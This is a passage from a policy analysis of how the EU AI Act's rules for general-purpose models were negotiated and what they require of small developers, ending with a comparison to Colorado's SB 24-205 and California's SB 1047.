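That industry consisted largely of two companies. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023, had raised €105 million within four weeks and still had about 20 employees that autumn. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had recently announced $500 million of investment. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and a co-founder of and adviser to Mistral, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and legal liability, and of a productivity gap with the United States. Mistral denied trying to block regulation. It said it supported the law's aims but wanted rules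 for applications, not models.

The alarm had a reasonable basis. American developers could spread fixed compliance costs over far more revenue, and they had been on the market for longer. The European AI Forum warned that the extra requirements would raise operating costs and delay new companies' entry. If Europe's few developers gave up, European firms would have to build on American models, with little say over the terms.

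But this was an argument against Article 28b, which had no lower limit. It was much weaker against the tiered plans, which kept the expensive duties for the most capable models. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, supported tiers because they would let competitors to the largest companies emerge without heavy restrictions. The Mozilla Foundation, which advocates open software, went a little further and suggested letting small companies and research charities that released open models apply to have some duties waived.

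### Who would carry the duties instead

Opponents of the joint paper thought it would hurt far more small companies than it helped. If the law covered only applications, every firm that built a product on someone else's model would be responsible for that model's flaws.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, put this in terms of the "least-cost avoider", a principle in the economics of law which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, argues that a developer can fix a fault in a model once, while the companies downstream would have to fix it a thousand times. In symbols, it is cheaper to give the duty to the developer whenever

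C < n × c

where C is what the developer would spend, n the number of firms that use the model, and c what each of them would spend to deal with the same fault. To take invented figures, if the developer could test for a fault for €1 million and each of 500 firms would need €10,000 to do so, leaving the work to them would cost €5 million. The cost to each firm is also likely to be high, because it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model.

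Stanford CRFM added that developers are often large enough to dictate the terms of their contracts, so a small firm might be unable to demand the information it needs. The firm would then carry the legal duty without any way to get that information.

Smaller businesses also seem to have favoured duties for foundation models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted them, while members of DigitalEurope, a trade association that included some of the developers, argued against a two-tier regime. This counts against the claim that light rules for models would help small European companies, far more of which bought access to a large model than trained one.

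Researchers and civil society groups also opposed exempting foundation models from the law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said an exemption went "completely against the European values of protecting the public". AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that leaving these models out of the law would be a historic failure.

The least-cost argument does not justify every duty on model developers. The bias of a recruitment tool depends partly on how an employer uses it, and the model's developer cannot test for that. The three governments were right about risks of this kind, but they had no good answer for faults that arise in training and pass into every product built on the model.

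Estimates of the cost to developers were low, though they came from people who favored the rules. Stanford CRFM rated 13 of the 16 items on its own list for a public transparency report as "minimal cost" and the other three as "some cost", since developers already collect most of the information for their own purposes. It left out the cost of legal staff. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which put compliance at roughly 1 percent of total development costs for models of around 10^24 operations, an expense that both Mistral and Aleph Alpha could be expected to afford. Hacker was at the strict end of the debate and would have banned the open release of strong models even at 10^23 operations.

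### From 10^26 to 10^25 in ten days

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent national governments a new draft, which the Council of the EU circulated as a restricted document. The draft dropped pure self-regulation but let developers use codes of practice to show that they complied. It introduced the term "systemic risk" and presumed that a model belonged in the upper tier if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the American figure, or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

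The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written shortly afterwards, reports that the negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 and settled on 10^25. Developers above the line must assess and reduce systemic risks, while those below mainly have to provide documentation and respect copyright.

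The deal made two other changes to the November draft that helped smaller developers. First, the draft would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, while the deal required this only for models with systemic risk. Second, the draft would have automatically put any model with 10,000 business users in the upper tier, so a startup with a modest but popular model could have been among the most heavily regulated developers. Under the deal, reaching that number is one of several facts that the Commission may consider when it decides whether to add a model to the tier.

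So the deal was stricter than the draft for developers of the largest models and easier for most others. The texts do not show who proposed the exchange.

Few reasons for choosing 10^25 are known. At a briefing for journalists after the deal, Commission officials said that the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models and called it an initial threshold. They also said that lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with that aim because these were the two best-known models of that generation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers published in 2025, still gives the aim as capturing the most advanced models, and it puts the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler's figure of about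 $7 million was lower partly because it excluded salaries and experiments.

The draft's wording suggests a further reason. It already defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record, and it presumed that a model had them if it used more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much compute, so the presumption would have missed even the most advanced ones. A line at 10^25 removed this contradiction.

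*Data-Centric AI Governance* collects outside estimates of training compute, which show that a tenfold change in the threshold would have substantially affected which models it covered. These estimates are all uncertain because developers had mostly stopped publishing this information.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^24 (Hacker's preference) | Above 10^25 (the deal) | Above 10^26 (November draft, US order) |
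|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 3.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google, released in 2024) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

Hacker thought at the time that the threshold covered GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4. Hacker wanted the European Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard. Later pressure has mostly been to raise it, and the Commission now lists the threshold as under review.

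None of these accounts put a Mistral or Aleph Alpha model above the line. But the line was not far out of their reach, since a company that had raised €105 million could pay for a training run costing tens of millions. The threshold therefore gave European developers only a temporary exemption.

### What the lobbying records establish

Industry had far more access to the negotiators than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI over a similar period, two-thirds of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache proposed the high-risk label for chatbots.

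Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) bases its account of the two European startups on research by LobbyControl and Observatoire des Multinationales. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. Mistral also opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe. French senators criticized O's position as a conflict of interest. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation of AI, even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's.

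Position papers are better evidence of influence than meeting records, which prove access but rarely show that a meeting changed anybody's mind. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha asked the German government to regulate applications rather than models, and Germany then took that position. Aleph Alpha's influence is still uncertain, because the Commission's original design also regulated applications, and Microsoft had been asking for the same thing since at least March. Aleph Alpha also took a softer position in public, accepting documentation duties for all models and outside testing for closed ones in an October statement with the European AI Forum.

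The strongest evidence from France is a remark by Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, another AI startup. After a dinner with President Macron that Mistral also attended, Polu wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a decision based on it the next. This is first-hand testimony that a startup could influence French policy quickly, but the quoted remark does not mention the AI Act.

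Corporate Europe Observatory's claim about Microsoft is weaker. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft told national governments that the law should cover only the most capable category of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge, because the press did not report the plan for tiers until 17 October. But Open Future had published the Commission's two-tier proposal on 3 October. Microsoft may well have had good sources, but anyone who followed the subject closely could have written the paper without them.

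The three governments did not get what they asked for, because the deal contains binding duties for all general-purpose models, backed by penalties. They did get codes of practice, which appeared in the draft eight days after news of their paper. The Commission had used such codes in digital policy for a decade, so they might have appeared anyway. Both startups were content. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final law "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said late changes had improved it.

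### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The investment was only a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first weeks, but the news embarrassed governments that had defended the company as Europe's alternative to the large American companies.

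Some members of the Parliament felt misled. The Greens asked two commissioners, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the EU's transparency rules. The Commission said it would examine the partnership under competition law.

MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* established that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while pressing for softer rules. Officials and legislators had listened to Mistral's case for European independence without knowing about those talks. Bertuzzi also reported that many people involved in the law believed the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

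That is an inference from timing. A simpler explanation is that Microsoft had good reason to hold back once three governments were making its argument, whether or not it had any arrangement with Mistral. The two companies' written positions also differed by then. In its October paper, Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, including those of its partner OpenAI, while Mistral wanted no rules for models at all.

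## 2024: what the EU AI Act asks of developers above and below the line

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Most of the concessions to small companies in the final text are in the rules for high-risk systems. Under the rules for models, a developer's duties depend on how much compute it used and whether it published the model, and very little on the size of the company.

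### What every model developer must do

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model and offers it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The European Commission counts downloads, online access and building a model into an app as ways of offering it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Commission's later guidelines suggest 10^23 training operations as a rough starting point for the category. That is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, so the basic duties cover many developers who will never be subject to the stricter ones.

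Article 53 gives each provider four main tasks:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for regulators who ask to see it;
- give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its abilities and limits and can meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
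- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

None of these tasks depends on the provider's size. Recital 109 states that compliance should take account of size, and that small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply that are not excessively expensive. But recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create an exemption on its own. A small developer can therefore hope for little more than an easier way to perform the same duties.

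Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a European technical standard. A provider that does neither must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. For a small team, following the code is probably cheaper than designing and defending its own method.

### The exemption for open models

Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from both kinds of documentation. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission says that a qualifying provider from outside the EU doesn't need a representative either. Qualifying providers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

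Recital 102 justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and economic growth and that publishing them is itself a form of transparency. The second reason is only partly convincing, because an engineer with the weights can run and test a model but cannot tell from them how the developer chose its data or which tests the model failed. A small firm that builds on an open model may therefore learn less about how the model was developed than a firm that pays for a closed one.

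Under Recital 103, the exemption does not cover components that a company sells or otherwise makes money from, including through paid technical support or services on a software platform. This limit matters a good deal to startups. Some uses of personal data also count as payment, though there is an exception for transactions between microenterprises. Putting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it.

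Many developers of open models give away the weights and charge for hosting or support. On a strict reading of the Act, a startup that does this could lose the exemption, while a university or a rich company that releases a model for free would keep it.

The exemption for openly licensed models ends at the systemic-risk tier. According to Recital 104, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a provider whose model presents systemic risk. In 2023 the European AI Forum had asked for published models to have almost no further duties, however powerful they were. The final law grants something close to that, but only for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

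### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Recital 111, like the draft of November 2023, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test is relative, so a model that meets it one year may fail it two years later without having changed, because other developers' models have improved.

Regulators would struggle to apply such a test directly to every new model, so Article 51 adds the presumption at 10^25 operations. The count is cumulative, covering pre-training, fine-tuning, the generation of artificial training data, and any other work before deployment meant to make the model more capable. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate data and 10^24 for fine-tuning reaches a total of 1.05 × 10^25. This is just over the threshold, although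 pre-training alone would have left the model below it.

The threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances, so the presumption gradually covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. A guide to the Act for small firms from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, cites an Epoch AI count of 15 models worldwide above the line in February 2025. One was Mistral Large 2, from the company whose supporters had fought hardest against rules for models. Mistral had crossed the line within fourteen months of the deal, before the duties applied.

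Read literally, Article 51 also puts a model below the compute threshold in the upper tier if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The developer would then have to report it. However, the Commission's explanations describe only two ways into the tier, the compute threshold and a decision by the Commission. A small developer with an unusually efficient model is therefore unlikely to face enforcement for failing to report the model, but the text does not rule it out.

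### Two weeks' notice and a chance to object

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The second trigger usually matters more, because developers plan the size of a training run and can estimate its compute in advance with the 6 × N × D formula, so the two weeks may well begin before training does. If a provider fails to notify and the Commission finds out, the Commission can put the model in the tier anyway.

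The provider can send arguments with the notice, but it must show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The article seems to be written for a model that has high-impact capabilities but is still harmless, which would be difficult to prove. The Commission reads it more generously and also accepts the argument that a model above 10^25 operations isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. On that reading, the presumption should become easier to rebut as the most advanced models improve.

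The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's objection. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waited for an answer before complying would already be in breach. A small developer will also need test results to support its objection, and these come from much the same evaluations that the upper tier requires. A successful objection would spare it ongoing risk management and incident reporting, but probably not the cost of the first round of testing.

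### Designation below the line

The Commission can place a model in the upper tier at any level of compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
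- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
- the number of registered end users.

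The provider's own size is missing from the list. The Commission could therefore designate a startup's model.

Designation is the Act's main way of covering developers who reach frontier ability with little compute. But according to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full abilities better only after its release. By then, thousands of people may have copied an open model. Designation would still bind the developer, but too late to require tests or safeguards before the first release.

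Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider after six months, and every six months after a refusal, if the provider has new and detailed reasons. The article gives no equivalent right to a provider that crossed the compute line and failed to rebut the presumption, even if its model has since fallen far behind the frontier.

### What the upper tier adds

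Article 55 adds four duties to the basic ones. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also secure the model and its hardware against attack.

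| Duty | Closed model at or below 10^25 | Free open model at or below 10^25 | Any model above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
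| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the Commission has not designated the models below the line or accepted a rebuttal for those above it. It applies equally to firms of any size, because Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 contain no exemption or reduced duty for small companies. That choice is defensible because legislators based the tier on what a model can do. But it means the position of the line matters a great deal, since a small firm that crosses it takes on all the duties at once.

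The Commission can change that threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes technical parts of a law without a new legislative procedure, although the Parliament or the Council can block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. It sets no date and does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under the definition of high-impact capabilities, growth in the largest models is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

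The power is also narrow, since the Commission may only change the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators to them. Recital 111 allows a threshold to take into account how a developer will release a model or how many users the model may affect, so the Commission could perhaps set different thresholds for different kinds of release. An exemption based on the developer's headcount or revenue would almost certainly require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

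### Where size does count

The rules for high-risk systems also apply to firms of every size, but they make compliance cheaper for small ones.

Article 11, in its 2024 wording, lets SMEs supply technical documentation in a simplified form. The Commission must design the form for small and microenterprises, and the outside bodies that inspect products must accept it. This could save money, because a firm that fills in a form does not have to hire a lawyer to work out what the documentation should contain.

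Article 17 requires a quality management system with thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for testing and handling data, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. This system was the most expensive item in the 2021 cost estimates. The article's second paragraph makes implementation proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, but requires the same rigour and level of protection. A ten-person firm still needs all thirteen elements, though it might put one engineer in charge of several procedures that a large manufacturer would give to separate departments.

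Article 63 originally let microenterprises with no partner or linked companies meet some elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. It expressly kept every other duty, including risk management and incident reporting. Amendments in 2026 extended this relief to all SMEs and let somewhat larger firms use the simplified documentation too.

Article 62 keeps the help that the Commission proposed in 2021, such as lower assessment fees, and gives SMEs with an office or branch in the EU priority access to sandboxes. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide, sandboxes are free for SMEs, and a company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaches of the Act. For a firm unsure whether its product complies, that protection may matter more than free access.

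The guide illustrates the benefits of sandboxes with results from Britain's financial regulator. Companies that completed its sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment, and authorisation was 40 percent faster on average. The investment figure probably overstates the benefit. Regulators choose promising applicants and weak projects tend to drop out, so investors might have preferred the companies that finished even without the sandbox.

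### Fines

The sharpest difference between the two sets of rules is in the penalties. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the limit is whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has the same two figures but no such rule for small firms. With T as annual turnover:

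high-risk system from an SME: maximum fine = the lower of 0.03 × T and €15 million

general-purpose model from any provider: maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine, high-risk system | Maximum fine, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million (SME) | €60,000 | €15 million |
| €20 million (SME) | €600,000 | €15 million |
| €50 million (SME) | €1.5 million | €15 million |
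| €1 billion (large firm) | €30 million | €30 million |

The lower cap on fines for SMEs applies only to fines under Article 99. A small firm could easily miss this, since the Future of Life Institute's guide describes the cap as though it applied to the Act's fines in general.

These are ceilings, and actual fines should be far smaller for a small company. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the seriousness and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The provider gets a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A €15 million fine on a company with €2 million in turnover would be hard to defend in court, but that worst case is still more than seven times the company's annual sales. The negotiators may have assumed that only large companies would train general-purpose models,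 but Article 101 also covers the basic duties, which begin at a far lower level of compute.

### Three developers under the Act

A startup that trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens would use about 5 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, half the threshold. It would have to perform the four tasks in Article 53 and, if it is based outside Europe, appoint a representative. It would not have to notify the Commission, and the model rules would not require it to test for systemic risk. If it publishes the model under a free licence and does not charge for it, it would need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

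The startup could still come under the stricter rules, even though its model is at half the threshold. If it trains the same model with another 6 × 10^24 operations before releasing a new version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that this will happen, probably soon after it approves the plan. The Commission could also designate the first version as a model with systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

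Suppose an independent laboratory with 60 employees and modest revenue wants to release an open model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. Training takes 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, but the laboratory is still an SME. The Council's text of December 2022 would have exempted it from the requirements for general-purpose AI, but under the final Act it must meet all of them, including both kinds of documentation, because the open-source exemption does not cover models above the threshold.

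The laboratory can probably afford this, since it has paid for a training run three times as large as one that the European Commission estimates would cost tens of millions of euros. Staffing is the tighter constraint. If evaluation, security and incident reporting took six people, that would be a tenth of the workforce.

Publishing a model's weights also makes some of the duties harder to meet. The laboratory can protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them, and afterwards it has to learn about serious incidents from people who run the model on their own machines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model if talks are not enough, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Most of the work of reducing risk therefore has to happen before release. The laboratory's best chance of relief from these duties is to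 argue that its model falls well short of the frontier, and it has to be ready to comply while the Commission decides.

A firm of 20 people that sells recruitment software built on another company's model has the full set of high-risk duties, from managing risks to registering the product and affixing the CE mark, because the Commission's overview of the Act lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk. These duties don't depend on how much compute went into the underlying model. Fine-tuning the model does not normally make the firm a model provider itself, since the Commission's guidelines reserve that status for changes that use more than a third of the original compute.

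This firm gets most of the help that the laboratory does not: the simplified form, proportionate quality management, priority access to a sandbox and the lower cap on fines. Lower assessment fees help it little, because most sellers of recruitment software assess their own products. With 20 employees, it was too large for the simplified quality system of 2024 and became eligible only with the 2026 amendments.

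For a firm that builds on another developer's model, the biggest practical problem may be getting information about that model. Article 53 entitles the firm to documentation, and it can complain to the Commission if the developer fails to supply any. This right doesn't help if the firm chose an exempt open model, because the developer had no duty to write the documentation.

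## 2024: Colorado's headcount exemption and California's vetoed cost test

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for models. In 2024, two American states each tried one of these approaches. Colorado passed a law on using AI in decisions about people's jobs, loans and housing, and exempted some organisations with fewer than 50 employees from part of it. The state replaced the law before it took effect. California's legislature passed a bill on very expensive models, but the governor vetoed it.

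### Colorado's exemption for small deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that help make "consequential decisions". These are decisions that materially affect whether, or on what terms, a resident gets education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service. The law distinguished developers, who make such systems, from deployers, who use them. For example, a landlord who screens tenants with bought software is a deployer.

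Most deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, write impact assessments, and explain on their websites which systems they used and how they managed the risk of discrimination. The costs of all three are mostly fixed. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees would have been exempt from these duties. They would still have had to notify people in plain language, let them correct wrong data and let them appeal. A rejected tenant would therefore have had much the same rights against a small landlord as against a large one.

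JD Supra lists the conditions. A deployer had to:

- have fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees when it started using the system and for as long as it used it;
- not train the system on its own data;
- use the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed;
- make certain information from an impact assessment available to consumers.

The conditions on training and purpose meant that a small firm qualified only if it left the system roughly as the developer had tested it. As in Hacker's least-cost argument, one assessment by the developer can serve every customer, but only if they all use the same product. If a recruitment agency with 12 employees lets the software learn from its past hires, the developer's assessment no longer describes the system the agency uses. The software is also more likely to discriminate, because past hiring decisions may have been biased. Many firms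 customise software with their own data, so the exemption covered fewer firms than the headcount limit alone would have.

It also made no allowance for small developers, so a three-person company that sold tenant-screening software would have had the same duties as a large competitor.

### Delays and a replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with reservations. CFO Dive reports that he and other state officials worried about its effects on innovation and competition. The exemption could not settle those worries because it did not cover startups that made the software or customers with 50 or more employees.

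The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it over two years and three sessions (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026), but in 2025 they agreed only to postpone it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. A federal court temporarily stopped enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The best-documented challenge to the law thus came from a large developer, which an exemption for small deployers would not have helped. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect.

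The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments for everyone (Holland & Knight, 2026). This in effect extends most of the small-deployer exemption to firms of every size. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions exemptions for organisations that comply with certain other laws but none based on headcount. All other deployers must tell people when they use a covered tool, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, correct wrong personal data, offer human review and keep records for three years.

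The replacement changes little for small firms that met the old conditions, and it probably adds some record-keeping for them. It mainly benefits larger deployers and small ones that train systems on their own data. Dropping the headcount test also removes the jump in obligations at 50 employees, the size at which French firms had stopped growing.

Two other provisions should help small firms. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before suing. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for another's discrimination. A large software vendor therefore can't use its standard contract to make a small customer pay for the vendor's discrimination, but the customer can't shift the cost of its own discrimination to the vendor either.

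### California puts a price on the compute line

SB 1047 dealt with models rather than decisions. Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that Colorado focused on the business sector or application, while California focused on the complexity of the model. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage.

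*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the amended bill, lists the duties of developers of a "covered model". The bill would have required them to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, publish a safety plan, test the model before release, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

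The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. It also covered models that developers expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024, so a company could not have escaped the bill by training more efficiently. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, amendments in June removed the capability test and limited the bill to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

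Wiener announced the cost test at a town hall meeting. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* quoted him as saying, "We’re not looking to cover startups." The concern about covering startups was reasonable, given how quickly computing gets cheaper.

The bill priced the compute at the average market rate for cloud services at the start of training, so a developer with its own chips or a generous discount could not use its lower costs to avoid the law. The test can be written as two conditions:

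C > 10^26 and p × C > $100 million

C is training compute, and p is the market price of one operation. Whichever condition is harder to meet sets the real threshold. The table uses Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in 2024 and halves the price every two years, following the trend they use.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
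| 2024 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $18 million | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $9 million | 1.1 × 10^27 |

By 2030 a company could have trained a model with ten times the bill's compute figure and still had no obligations under the bill. The bill would also have raised the dollar amount with inflation each year, pushing the threshold up slightly faster.

This protects small developers well, but regardless of how dangerous their models become. Given the same fall in prices and Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year, an ability that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $1.4 million in 2026. It was also uncertain whether the largest companies would stay covered. Their training runs were growing quickly, which gave legislators reason to hope so, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover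 them, whatever they cost to train.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recognized part of this problem in June. It considered that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. It therefore proposed letting a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. The agency could not change the $100 million threshold, and the committee noted that the legislature might have to lower it if dangerous models came to cost less than that.

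In practice, the agency could only have relaxed the compute threshold. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would have covered no additional models as long as $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, which would have been true by 2027 even if cloud prices had started at twice Heim and Koessler's estimate.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Many startups fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new data, often for a specific job. SB 1047 treated the result as a new covered model, and the startup as its developer, only if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible.

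The committee doubted that this was fair to original developers, since fine-tuning changes a model with very little compute. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times fewer. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against the consequences if a customer substantially altered its model this way.

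This was generous to small firms, but it was the hardest part of the bill for developers of open models, because they cannot monitor what people do with downloaded weights. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability for uses outside their control would discourage them from publishing models. Mozilla (2024) accepted that responsibility should be shared but wanted it tailored and proportionate.

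Small firms had an indirect interest in this dispute. A startup building on a free model would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it would have lost its cheapest supplier if a company such as Meta stopped publishing its models. In mid-2024 this concerned future models, since even Meta's largest was below the threshold.

### The startup campaign

The large technology companies opposed SB 1047 from the start, and many startups joined them in June. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website that helped Californians write to their legislators. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the best-known claim in the Y Combinator letter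 is that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) argued that following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees for the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, would be expensive and might discourage people from founding companies in California. The letter added that the state relied heavily on capital gains taxes, so its budget could suffer if even a small share of startups moved elsewhere.

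In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The claim that developers could be jailed referred to a statement they would have to sign under penalty of perjury, and Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not a wrong prediction. Wiener also argued that developers could not avoid the bill by moving to another state, because it would apply to any developer doing business in California.

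Andreessen Horowitz (2024) responded a month later, arguing in more detail that the bill would reach startups. It called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because several companies it had funded had raised well over that amount to train models. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single training run, not the total a company had raised. A startup with $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of it on one run to be covered. Both sides used "startup" loosely. Wiener meant a company without much money, while some companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio were young but very rich.

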